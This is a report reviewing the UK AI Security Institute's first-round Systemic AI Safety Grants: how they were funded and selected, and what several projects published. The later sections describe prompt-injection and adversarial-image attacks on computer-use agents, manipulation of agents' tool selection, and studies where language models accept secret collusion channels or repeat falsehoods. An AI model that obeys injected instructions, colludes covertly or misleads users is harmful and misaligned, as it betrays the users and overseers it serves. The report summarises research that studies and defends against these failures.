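# Projects funded in the first round of the UK Systemic AI Safety Grants

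## What the grants were for and how the twenty projects were chosen

The Systemic AI Safety Grants fund research on protecting society from the risks of using artificial intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body best known for testing advanced AI models, runs the programme. On 3 April 2025 AISI named the first twenty projects, each receiving up to £200,000 for about a year of work. Their subjects include judicial decisions, clinical software, telecom networks and disinformation during security incidents. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, so the documents inviting applications use that name.

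The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of questions and answers for applicants, defines systemic AI safety as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from present and future risks of AI deployment. AISI's main line of work, by contrast, is model safety, which means making the AI models themselves safer, for instance by measuring what harm they could do and developing technical measures to reduce it.

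The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used misinformation as an example to show applicants which projects were in scope. According to its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, research on how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, given that AI output is often unreliable, was in scope, but research on fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen material) to give true answers more often was not. Ministers had already made much the same distinction. Their example in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* was to curb fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them rather than on the image generators. The distinction also applies to cyber-attacks. A model safety team tests whether a model can help an attacker, while a systemic safety team, as AISI explained in its launch post, studies how vulnerable critical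 infrastructure is to such an attack and how to make it less so.

AISI wanted work focused on the next two to five years and had less interest in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. It was open to a wide range of subjects. Its examples covered ten sectors, including education, food, water and energy, and problems that cut across sectors, such as insurance against AI risks and infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over several steps with limited supervision).

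The definition is harder to apply to work on AI agents than to the misinformation example. AISI invited studies of collusion between agents, which are about the behaviour of models at least as much as the society around them. One strand of the portfolio AISI funded goes further. Its stated aim is to improve the decision theory of AI systems so that they make safer choices, which is closer to model safety than to anything in the misinformation example.

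### The money

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024 with a budget of up to £8.5 million. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published the same day, set out a plan to award around twenty exploratory grants first and invite bids for more substantial ones later. When the call opened that autumn, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million, which left up to £4.5 million for later grants.

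The published terms offered grants of up to £200,000, so the round's twenty grants should have cost no more than £4 million. The total would have been lower if any team asked for less than the maximum or the funders trimmed its costs. Applicants gave an approximate budget at first, and only those who passed the first stage had to supply a detailed one. AISI repeated the words "up to" when it announced the awards, and neither that announcement nor its later grants page gives a total or the value of any single award.

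### From three hundred applications to twenty

The call was open for six weeks, from 15 October to 26 November 2024. Project leads needed a post at a UK-based organisation eligible for funding from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, or at a non-academic organisation that could lawfully receive a government subsidy. Universities, companies, civil society groups and parts of government could qualify as hosts. Researchers without a host could not apply.

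Researchers abroad could co-lead a project but could not lead one, even if the UK lead stepped down. International partners could receive at most 30% of a grant, or £60,000 of the maximum £200,000. Each person could lead one application and co-lead one other. AISI did not limit how many applications an institution could submit.

Two branches of UKRI ran the review: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which funds business. According to *Strengthening AI resilience*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) post that announced the winners, more than 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed the 82 on merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group and, according to AISI, an EPSRC member. AISI made the final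 choice of twenty.

AISI gave the number of applications only as "over 300", so the success rates based on it are upper limits. At most 27% of applications reached the panel, and 24% of those won a grant. The overall success rate was at most just under 7%, or about one in fifteen.

These rates show that the round was severe, and the first cut was also quick. UKRI set aside one week for it, beginning two days after the deadline, and asked each reviewer for about three hours, according to its call for volunteer reviewers, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024). If 150 people gave three hours each, they spent 450 hours on 300 applications, or an hour and a half per application, divided among however many reviewers read it. AISI's announcement does not say how many did, though the number affects how reliable the scores were. Using data from a different UKRI exercise, the UK Metascience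 Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) found that the consistency of reviewers' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Nine reviewers sharing ninety minutes would have had ten minutes each. It therefore seems likely that chance played some part in which applications reached the panel.

AISI told applicants that it "may use partial randomisation" in the first cut. In partial randomisation, reviewers score the applications as usual, and the funder then draws lots among the fundable ones close to the cut-off, on the theory that scores cannot reliably separate them. In its account of the selection, AISI says the reviewers produced the shortlist and does not mention a lottery. The Metascience Unit, which works across UKRI and its parent department, reported in June 2025 that it had run trials of partial randomisation and thought the evidence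 too thin to call it a highly effective tool. The unit did not name the funding calls involved in its summary, so it is unclear whether EPSRC drew lots in this round. If it did, the lottery affected only which applications reached the panel, since the panel had to review every shortlisted application against all the criteria.

AISI had more discretion in the last step than a ranking by merit would have allowed. Under its rules, it selected projects based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives", which included finding research groups that AISI did not know or had underestimated. It also praised the final list for its breadth. A funder that wants breadth will sometimes choose a good project in an area no other project covers over a slightly better one in an area with many, so the twenty may not be the panel's top twenty.

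### Who won, and when

Sixteen institutions lead the twenty projects. The University of Oxford leads three, the University of Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, and the other thirteen institutions lead one each. Universities lead seventeen of the projects. The other three are led by the Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for data science and AI, the health technology company Newton's Tree, and the science and research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

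Two projects list overseas partners. Oxford is working on the reliability of information with McGill University and the research institute Mila, both in Montreal. The University of Southampton is working on privacy with University College London and Queensland University of Technology in Australia. AISI had told applicants that it particularly valued teams joining academia, industry and civil society, but the published list gives only one organisation for thirteen of the twenty projects. The only university-led team listed with companies is King's College London, with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics. The list may understate collaboration between sectors, because its organisations column corresponds to the project leads, and the call also allowed partners and subcontractors who did not help lead the work.

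The funded projects cover health, finance, law, transport and the labour market, all of which AISI had given as examples in its call. No project title mentions biosecurity or insurance, which AISI had also suggested.

According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the official listing of the call, AISI planned to decide by mid-January 2025 and to start the grants on 5 February. AISI's blog index, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, dates the public announcement to 3 April 2025, about two months after the planned start. Some later pages give the wrong date. For example, Granted AI's *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants*, on a site that lists funding opportunities, puts the awards in March 2026. That error could mislead anyone judging results, because twelve-month projects announced in April 2025 should have been finishing by then, not starting.

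### What counted as success, and what became of phase two

AISI named two primary success criteria for phase one. The projects should identify promising directions for the larger grants of phase two, and they should help form a shared understanding of systemic AI safety, within the cohort and beyond it. To serve the second aim, AISI required grantees to attend regular meetings and present work in progress. Under the grant terms, the teams keep their intellectual property, but they must make every reasonable effort to publish what they learn and must release any software under an open-source licence.

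The first criterion assumes a second phase. UKRI promised reviewers future rounds "with more substantial awards", but applicants learned only that information about how to get this funding would come later. None appears to have been published. AISI's blog index, which runs to 26 October 2026, has entries for the opening of the call and the twenty awards, but none announcing that a second phase has been opened, cancelled or replaced. This is limited evidence, because the index also has no entry announcing AISI's Challenge Fund, which certainly opened. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, a page whose text dates from about mid-2025, is more useful. It described the systemic grants as closed to applications, with twenty projects under way, and invited researchers to apply to the Challenge Fund. It did not mention a further round of systemic grants.

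AISI has since put money into two other funds. The UK government launched the first, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, a month before AISI named the systemic grantees (*Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*). The second, the Alignment Project, funds research on AI systems that act against their users' or makers' intentions. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) sets out its terms. AISI announced the project's first cohort in February 2026.

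| | Systemic grants, phase one | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £4 million planned | £5 million | £15 million in August 2025, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Per project | up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could lead | UK-based organisations, including companies | universities and non-profits worldwide | research bodies, non-profits and companies, in the UK and abroad |
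| Main subject | society and infrastructure | AI security, including critical systems, misuse and human oversight | misaligned AI systems |

The Challenge Fund is more similar to the seed grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities that AISI's Societal Resilience Team was funding through the Challenge Fund: excessive reliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. All four would fit the 2024 call's definition of systemic AI safety. But the Challenge Fund's grants are no bigger than the seed grants were, so they are not the larger second-stage awards that AISI had planned, and the government did not present the fund as phase two. Its £5 million is close to the £4.5 million left over from the Seoul announcement, but none of these official pages connects the two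 sums.

The Alignment Project offers larger grants, but mostly for model safety as the 2024 call used the term. In August 2025, AISI's guidance for the project still referred to the "Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme". The name may mean that a second phase was still planned, or it may only be an old label.

Most likely, phase two lapsed without an announcement, and AISI's interest in the subject moved to the Challenge Fund and to its own staff. This is an inference from the lack of an announcement and from the timing. AISI changed a good deal in those months, and in *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), described a "clearer, more focused remit" that the new name reflected. The apparent lapse also makes the first success criterion hard to assess. The projects may well have found promising directions for larger grants, but with no larger grants on record, nobody outside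 AISI can tell whether it followed them.

### How to tell whether a paper came from a grant

The round is hard to judge by its publications because most of the winners are established academics who hold several grants at once and were writing on related subjects before they received this one. A paper by a funded researcher on the funded topic may not have resulted from AISI's grant.

The best evidence that a grant funded a paper is the paper's acknowledgement. A clear acknowledgement names EPSRC, AISI and the project title, or gives the grant's reference number. Thanking AISI alone is not enough, because the same researcher could also have money from the Challenge Fund or the Alignment Project. If a paper credits several funders, it is unknown how much of the work the grant paid for.

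Readers can also use UKRI's public database of awards to confirm a grant's title and holder, and sometimes its value. Grant holders report their own outputs to the database, so a missing paper may just not have been reported yet.

The teams and their institutions have also made statements on project websites or in university news. These are good evidence that a project exists and of who works on it, but are less reliable on detail. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* links two of the university's grant holders, Adel Bibi and Nick Hawes, to AISI's announcement, but wrongly describes the list of awards as a new national strategy. A team's plain statement that a tool or dataset came out of the grant deserves more weight than a press office's summary.

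A paper that was public before February 2025 cannot have come from a grant due to start that month. A late publication date is much weaker evidence against a link to the grant, because journals can take a year or more to publish. A publication, dataset or tool is an acknowledged output if its text credits the grant. Without that credit, work by the funded team on the funded question in the right period is at most a probable output.

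## Projects on misinformation and personal privacy

Two of the twenty projects deal with false or misleading information, and two deal with AI's ability to reveal information that people would rather keep private. The award column shows the £200,000 maximum because the UK AI Security Institute did not announce individual amounts.

| Project | Leads | Organisations | Award | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
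| Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity | Michael Bronstein, Reihaneh Rabbany, Shenyang Huang | University of Oxford, McGill University, Mila | up to £200,000 | dataset and paper on the credibility of websites (acknowledged) |
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva, Sam Stockwell | Alan Turing Institute | up to £200,000 | policy report on AI and crises (linked to the grant by a team member's statement) |
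| PRIV-LOC | Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe, Michael Milford | University of Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | up to £200,000 | test of how well AI models locate photos (acknowledged) |
| WearAI | Mark McGill, Richard Jones, Tanaya Guha | University of Glasgow, University of Edinburgh | up to £200,000 | not assessed |

### Predicting which websites are credible

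The Oxford-led team has published CrediBench, a dataset for training and testing models that predict how credible a website is. Most automated work on misinformation assesses one claim or post at a time. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry et al., 2026) argues that this approach overlooks how misinformation often spreads through sites that link to each other, and how those links change over time.

All three project leads are among the paper's twelve authors. Its acknowledgements name EPSRC, AISI and the project title, and also credit an EPSRC fellowship, an EPSRC research hub and two Canadian funders.

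The team starts from Common Crawl, which publishes a new copy of much of the public web about once a month. The team turns each copy into a graph of web domains connected by hyperlinks from one to another. It drops domains with fewer than three connections, reasoning that people searching for information rarely need them, and then adds the text of each remaining domain's pages. The public dataset covers eight months. The experiments use October to December 2024, around the US presidential election, and the graph for each of those months has 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links.

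A language model turns each site's text into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar texts get similar values. A graph neural network produces a second list from the links between sites. It starts with random numbers for every domain and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of neighbouring domains, so it can learn only from the pattern of links. Sites up to three links away were informative. The team joins the two lists and feeds them to a small neural network, which makes the prediction. To account for time, the team averages the lists over successive months.

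The team tested the models on two tasks. In the first, the models predicted a score between 0 and 1 for each of 11,520 news domains, and the team compared these scores with a composite of ratings from six expert sources. In the second, the models classified domains as reliable or unreliable, using DomainRel, a set of 662,575 labels that the team compiled from eight existing sources. The table gives the best result of each type for December 2024.

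| Method | Average error in score | Accuracy in sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every domain | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, given the domain name | 0.162 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 | 54.4% |
| LightGBM, using features of the links | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| Links only | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text only | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Text and links, averaged over three months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

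Kondrup and colleagues summarise this as a fall in error from 0.162 to 0.107 and a rise in accuracy from 56% to 85%, but the two starting points come from different methods. The 0.162 is the error of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, when given only the domain's name. The 56% is the accuracy of LightGBM, an older technique that combines many decision trees. LightGBM had a lower error than GPT-5-mini on the scoring task, at 0.145. Giving every site the average score produces an error of 0.167, which GPT-5-mini barely improved on.

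CrediBench's error was about a quarter lower than LightGBM's, whereas the headline figures imply a third. Even that comparison slightly favours CrediBench, because the version of LightGBM originally designed for this task relied partly on data from commercial services, and the team could reproduce only the features that its own data supplied. A larger current language model with web search would also be a stronger baseline than GPT-5-mini. The results still support the paper's main scientific claim, that text and links together work better than either alone on both tasks. The evidence that using data from several months helps is weaker, since averaging over three months reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.107 and raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

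A more serious problem is that the accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well misinformation is detected. Well over 90% of the DomainRel labels come from collections of phishing sites (sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords or money) and the legitimate sites that go with them. Only 4,818 domains come from lists about misinformation. A fake bank login page and a partisan news site that invents stories are both unreliable, but there is no obvious reason why the same signals should expose both.

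The team checked this by training a classifier on one type of site and testing it on all types. Training on phishing sites alone gave 76.4%, almost as good as the 77.4% from training on all types. Training on misinformation sites alone gave 47.1%, slightly worse than random guessing. That classifier probably gave nearly every site the same label.

The test set is also mostly phishing data, so the 47.1% means that learning to recognise misinformation does not help a model recognise phishing. The transfer results do not establish how well the full model does on misinformation, because they include no separate score for the misinformation domains, which is the number that matters most for this grant. The scoring task is better evidence because all of its sites are news domains rated by experts. The improvement there is real but moderate, and the best model's largest single error in December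 was still 0.515, about half the scale.

Anyone using such a model would also need to keep it up to date. Only 19% of the links in the three months appear in all three. A model that used only links scored 74.3% on data from November, the month it was trained for, but 54.0% on data from December. A model that also used text fell less, from 81.5% to 79.2%.

The team has released the data, the code and a software package that returns credibility scores for domains. An AI agent searching the web could in principle check those scores before relying on a page, which would connect the dataset to the "trustworthy AI agents" in the project's title. CrediBench tests predictors of credibility, so it does not measure whether agents give better answers with the scores.

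### AI and disinformation in a crisis

The Alan Turing Institute's project is about the first hours after a terrorist attack, when rumours spread mainly on social media. The institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published *Adding Fuel to the Fire: AI Information Threats and Crisis Events* in February 2026. Two of the three project leads, Stockwell and Janjeva, wrote it with Broderick McDonald, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*.

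The link to the grant rests on a statement the team made before publication. In evidence to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, wrote that CETaS was studying AI-enabled information threats under AISI's grants programme and would publish its report in early 2026. The report's subject, author and date all match. Based on Stockwell's statement alone, the report is a probable output of the grant, though the link is firm.

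The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and ran a simulated security incident involving AI, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. They identified at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI information threats played a role, Poland Insight reported in *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The period begins with the murder of three girls in Southport, which led to riots across the UK, and ends with the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia.

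*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes three ways AI can do damage. People use it to make false content, such as a deepfake image, viewed more than 10 million times, that appeared to show a Bondi survivor faking his injuries. They also use it to spread content through automated accounts and websites that rewrite trending stories. Finally, chatbots may repeat falsehoods in an authoritative tone when users ask what is going on. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, misidentified old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

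Chatbots also mistake genuine content for fake. Grok labelled a genuine police video of a London protest as fake, and that claim had two million views, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*.

The count of 15 shows only that the problem recurs. There is no matching figure for crises in which AI played no part, and "played a role" covers anything from a few synthetic images to a false story that helped to start a riot. Southport is the most serious case, and even there AI's contribution is uncertain. Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect, was set up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. The researchers say this "suggests" that AI-generated misinformation helped to put falsehoods into circulation. That is a fair reading, but the evidence about how that story was written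 is circumstantial.

A parliamentary inquiry blamed the lack of facts about the suspect, which allowed rumours to spread. People would very likely have spread rumours without AI. Stockwell told the news agency Newseria that only about 4 to 5% of disinformation around the European elections came from AI tools and that there was no evidence AI had directly influenced election results, as Poland Insight reported. Elections allow weeks for corrections, so the figure may not apply to a riot. Still, it suggests that AI's share of the harm in a crisis should be measured before anyone assumes it is large.

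The recommendations mostly concern institutions, so the project fits well within AISI's definition of systemic safety. The report recommends that the government create a crisis response plan specific to AI, with indicators to monitor, thresholds for when a threat is severe enough to escalate, and formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies. It also recommends official fact-checking guidance for schools, universities and the public.

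The main proposal for the companies is that chatbots show a prominent warning whenever someone asks about an incident that is still unfolding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, would set up new channels for sharing intelligence about threats. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, would look at the advertising money behind AI-generated falsehoods in a planned summer 2026 consultation on fraudulent advertising.

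The team's examples support the advertising proposal best. Channel3Now appears to have been a business. Stockwell reports that after a car drove into a crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts that seemed to be after engagement revenue. Removing the income would weaken that motive whether or not the posts came from AI. The chatbot warning is sensible and easy to add, but it can affect only people who ask a chatbot and read the warning.

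CETaS also sees uses for AI in responding to crises, such as DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories they believe. In a test with about 2,000 participants, it reduced their confidence in those theories by around 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The CrediBench team cites this paper, and one of the team's members co-wrote it.

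The UK has since gained a National Centre for Information Defence, aimed at Russian disinformation and AI-driven fakes (Markovic, 2026, *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine*). The centre works on the same problem as the CETaS report, but that is weak evidence that the report influenced its creation.

### Working out where a photo was taken

PRIV-LOC is about a different use of images, in which a stranger takes a photo from social media and asks an AI model where it was taken. The project's first question was how often the model would be right. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The paper credits EPSRC and AISI and gives the PRIV-LOC title, so it is an acknowledged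 output of the project. It also had some support from the Responsible AI UK programme.

The team removed the location data stored in each image file and used the same prompt to ask every model to guess the country, city, neighbourhood, exact place and coordinates, and to give a reason. The main measure was the share of guesses within a given distance of the true location. The photos came from four existing collections: two sets of outdoor pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, a set of street views from around the world, and GPTGeoChat, whose 1,000 images resemble what people post on social media.

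OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, placing 61% of the social-media-like photos within 1 km. It placed only 11.6% of the street views even within 100 km. On the two Flickr sets, it placed 23.2% and 19.1% within 1 km. Among models whose weights anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B did best, at 36% on the social-media-like photos.

Grainge and colleagues conclude that the models are better at finding people and their surroundings than at the wider geography that disaster response or environmental monitoring would need. If so, the models became capable of harmful uses before useful ones. But text in the images may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. About 85% of the GPTGeoChat images contain text, and a model that can read a shop sign or a street name may need no other clue. The published scores do not separate photos with text from photos without it.

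This hardly reduces the danger to someone who posts a picture taken outside a café, since real photos often contain signs. But it means the 61% figure should not be applied to a picture of a garden or living room.

The 61% is also less exact than it looks. Every model's score on GPTGeoChat is a whole percentage, which would be unlikely with 1,000 photos. Either the team rounded the figures or it tested a smaller sample, perhaps 100 images. With 100, the margin of error would be about ten points in each direction, so GPT-4.1's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, both at 60%, would not be meaningful. At the bottom of the ranking, two Gemma models of different sizes have identical scores on every measure, including a failure rate of zero, although the paper reports that Gemma models consistently failed to give direct predictions. This looks like an error in processing the answers, but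 it does not affect the leading models.

Some of the low scores reflect refusals more than inability. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable coordinates for 61.4% of images, largely because it refused to answer, and it placed only 24% of the social-media-like photos within 1 km. If refusals counted as misses and were spread evenly across the four collections, it placed about 62% of the social-media-like photos it did answer within 1 km, level with GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o3 failed on a third of images but still had the best average record at naming the right city (41.3%) and country (77.5%). A ranking by accuracy therefore combines what a model can do with what its developer has trained it to decline, which a regulator would want to know separately.

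The method is close to the capability testing that AISI already does on models. The project is systemic because the team also considers who would use the ability. Besides stalkers and authoritarian governments, Grainge and colleagues discuss companies that might extract locations from users' photos and sell that data to advertisers. The team calls for safeguards but does not test any.

The leading models in the study are now out of date, but newer ones are still good at locating photos from subtle clues. In tests reported in *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city for 51.3% of photos, in a set that excluded pictures dominated by a famous landmark. PRIV-LOC used different photos and a different measure, so the two results do not show how fast models have improved.

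Wu's team, which is separate from PRIV-LOC, built GeoCloak to defend against this. They point out that refusals don't protect anyone from an attacker who can switch to a model that doesn't refuse, so GeoCloak alters the photo before its owner posts it. One AI model lists the clues that reveal the location and guesses where the photo was taken. Another edits those clues, for instance by changing a sign, and can add small changes to the pixels that mislead AI models. The software then checks that the main objects remain and that the picture looks much the same. It repeats the process until the first model can no longer guess correctly or the attempts run out.

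GeoCloak cut the rate of correct city guesses from 41.2% to 9.9% across a range of models and techniques, while the better of two earlier defences cut it to 19.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 51.3% to 13.8%. GeoCloak typically cost 32 cents and took about eight minutes per photo. Wu and colleagues also found that the most revealing clue is often a small, easily overlooked detail, such as a floor sign in Khmer script that places a scene in Cambodia. That fits the suspicion that text accounts for much of the 61%.

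GeoCloak requires the user to provide the photo's true location. This information goes to the companies that supply the models, unless the user or a trusted organisation runs the models on its own machines. GeoCloak also cannot protect copies of photos that are already online. The strongest model still identified the city in about one in seven photos, which is poor protection for somebody hiding from a violent former partner.

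### AI in wearable devices

Editing a photo before posting it also works only if the person who wants privacy controls the photo, and someone who walks past a stranger wearing smart glasses does not. WearAI examines what its title calls the "societal vulnerabilities" exposed by AI in context-aware wearables, which are devices that sense and interpret the wearer's surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute grouped it with PRIV-LOC and described the aim as finding sociotechnical solutions to the privacy concerns such devices raise, meaning solutions that combine technical measures with rules and social practices. The description doesn't specify which devices the team would study or whether it would concentrate on wearers or the people around them.

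## Projects on AI agents, machine decisions and secure computing

Six projects deal with AI systems that act or give advice on people's behalf, or with the computers those systems run on. A project marked "not assessed" may still have published work.

| Project | Leads | Organisations | Award | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents | Adel Bibi, Philip Torr, Adam Mahdi | University of Oxford | up to £200,000 | three papers on attacks and biases (acknowledged), one more (probable) |
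| Understanding and Improving the Behaviour of AI Agents in Competitive and Cooperative Games | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle, Shay B. Cohen | University of Edinburgh | up to £200,000 | none found in a limited search |
| Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents | Yali Du | King's College London | up to £200,000 | paper and test software on large groups of agents (probable) |
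| Strategic Decision-Making and Cooperation among AI Agents | Syed A. R. Zaidi, Zeinab Nezami, Maryam Hafeez | University of Leeds | up to £200,000 | not assessed |
| AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model | Nick Hawes, Ruth Chang | University of Oxford | up to £200,000 | not assessed |
| C3Infer | Marios Kogias, Hamed Haddadi | Imperial College London | up to £200,000 | none found in a limited search |

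### Agents that operate computers

Bibi's project studies agents that read a screen or web page and click and type for the user. Bibi told the University of Oxford that these agents can already send emails and make bank transactions. The project would look for ways to attack the agents, build new tests, and work towards certifying and defending them.

One common attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, measured how often this works. They set 18 everyday tasks, such as checking a calendar or ordering food, on copies of six popular websites. They paired each task with 35 versions of a hostile message, making 630 combinations, and placed the message where an outsider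 could plausibly write on the site. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked through to the attacker's page, because from then on the attacker controls what the agent reads.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
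| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Overall, 948 of the 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. A low attack success rate does not always mean an agent is safe. Llama 4 Maverick completed only four of the 18 tasks when nobody was attacking it, so it may have avoided some traps because it was less capable. In a controlled comparison on one task, changing only the kind of element the agent had to click raised the attack success rate from 6–9% to 46–66%, depending on the model.

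The most important result for systemic safety is that successful attacks on GPT-5, the hardest model to fool, also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. For DeepSeek-R1, the easiest to fool, the figure was only 39.1%. An attacker could therefore develop attacks against the strongest agent and expect them to work on users of the others, so having many competing products protects society less than one might hope. All six models are from 2025 and the percentages are out of date, but researchers can add new attacks and run the benchmark on newer models.

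All three project leads are authors of the paper, and they acknowledge a "UK AISI Fast Grant" in it. Before the programme opened, Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* also used the name "Fast Grants", so the acknowledgement almost certainly refers to this round. The paper had other funding, including a UKRI fellowship.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents through images instead of text. They altered an image too subtly for a person to notice, but an agent that captured it in a screenshot carried out the attacker's commands. The images still worked with user requests and screen layouts that the team had not used when making them. The method needs access to the model's internal weights, so it most directly threatens agents that run on openly downloadable models. Bibi also credits the Fast Grant for this paper,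 but it first appeared in March 2025, only weeks after the planned start of the grants, so the money can hardly have paid for the original work.

Agents also choose between outside services, known as tools, for jobs such as fetching a weather forecast. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models favour some tools over others that do the same job. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the user's request in meaning, but the features the team measured explained less than 40% of the variation. Extra training on text about one language-detection service raised that service's share of choices from 0.6% to 12.8%.

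The team proposes having a small model list the tools that can do the job and then pick one at random. The lists almost never included an unsuitable tool but left out 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to suppliers, but it may be worse for users when one tool is cheaper or more accurate than another. Bibi and Torr credit a "2025 UK AISI Systemic Safety Grant", the clearest acknowledgement in the three papers.

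A supplier could exploit these biases. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite a tool's name and description repeatedly, checking each time how often agents chose it. With DeepSeek's model, the tool's average share of selections rose from about 20% to 82%. Adding a fixed passage of self-praise worked even better on five of the six models. But when the agents' models reworded every description in neutral language, the fixed passage lost most of its effect, while the automated rewrites kept more of theirs. The paper is a probable output of the grant because Bibi and Torr are among its authors, but it does not visibly credit the funding.

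All four papers find and measure weaknesses, and two also test partial defences. None certifies an agent by proving a limit on how often it will fail, although the project's full title includes certification.

### How agents come to collude or compete

Three other projects study how agents interact. In its grant call, the UK AI Security Institute warned that AI tools in finance could worsen collusion, potentially "even without human intent".

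For example, suppose two shops sell the same product, and each lets an AI agent set its price. Each agent's only instruction is to earn as much as possible. The first number in each cell is shop A's daily profit and the second is shop B's.

| | B charges a high price | B charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges a high price | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A charges a low price | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the shops compete for a single day, both agents should charge the low price. A earns more that way whether B's price is high (14 instead of 10) or low (5 instead of 2), and the same is true for B. Each shop then earns 5.

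Now suppose the shops compete indefinitely, and B starts high and then copies whatever A charged the day before. If A keeps its price high, it earns 10 a day. If A switches to the low price for good, it earns 14 on the first day and 5 a day after that. By the end of the second day it has 19 instead of 20, and the gap grows every day. A now does best by keeping its price high. The agents have exchanged no messages and nobody has told them to collude, yet customers pay what a cartel would charge. If the agents could not see each other's prices, or knew which day would be the last, they would have reason to compete again.

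There is some evidence that language models behave this way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents tended to cooperate when they could, both when sharing network resources and when acting as rival sellers deciding how much to produce. Sellers in such a market cooperate by producing less, which keeps prices up. The results depended on the prompts and the models.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would collude if offered a secret advantage over other players, such as a private channel to a partner. When the models were told that the advantage was unfair, ten of twelve still accepted it at least 98% of the time. The other two always refused, but accepted much more often when the researchers described the same tools neutrally. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from never accepting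 the private channel to always accepting it. The study is weak evidence about whether agents would start colluding by themselves, because the researchers supplied the means to collude and one of the two games rewards bluffing. It is better evidence that a model's refusal in a test can depend on the tester's wording. Neither of these papers has a known connection to the grants.

The Edinburgh project uses games. It aims to understand how competition or collusion might emerge without designers intending it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its theme. The Leeds project is about agents in telecom networks, where unintended competition could also arise if each agent tried to secure capacity for its own users and together they congested the network.

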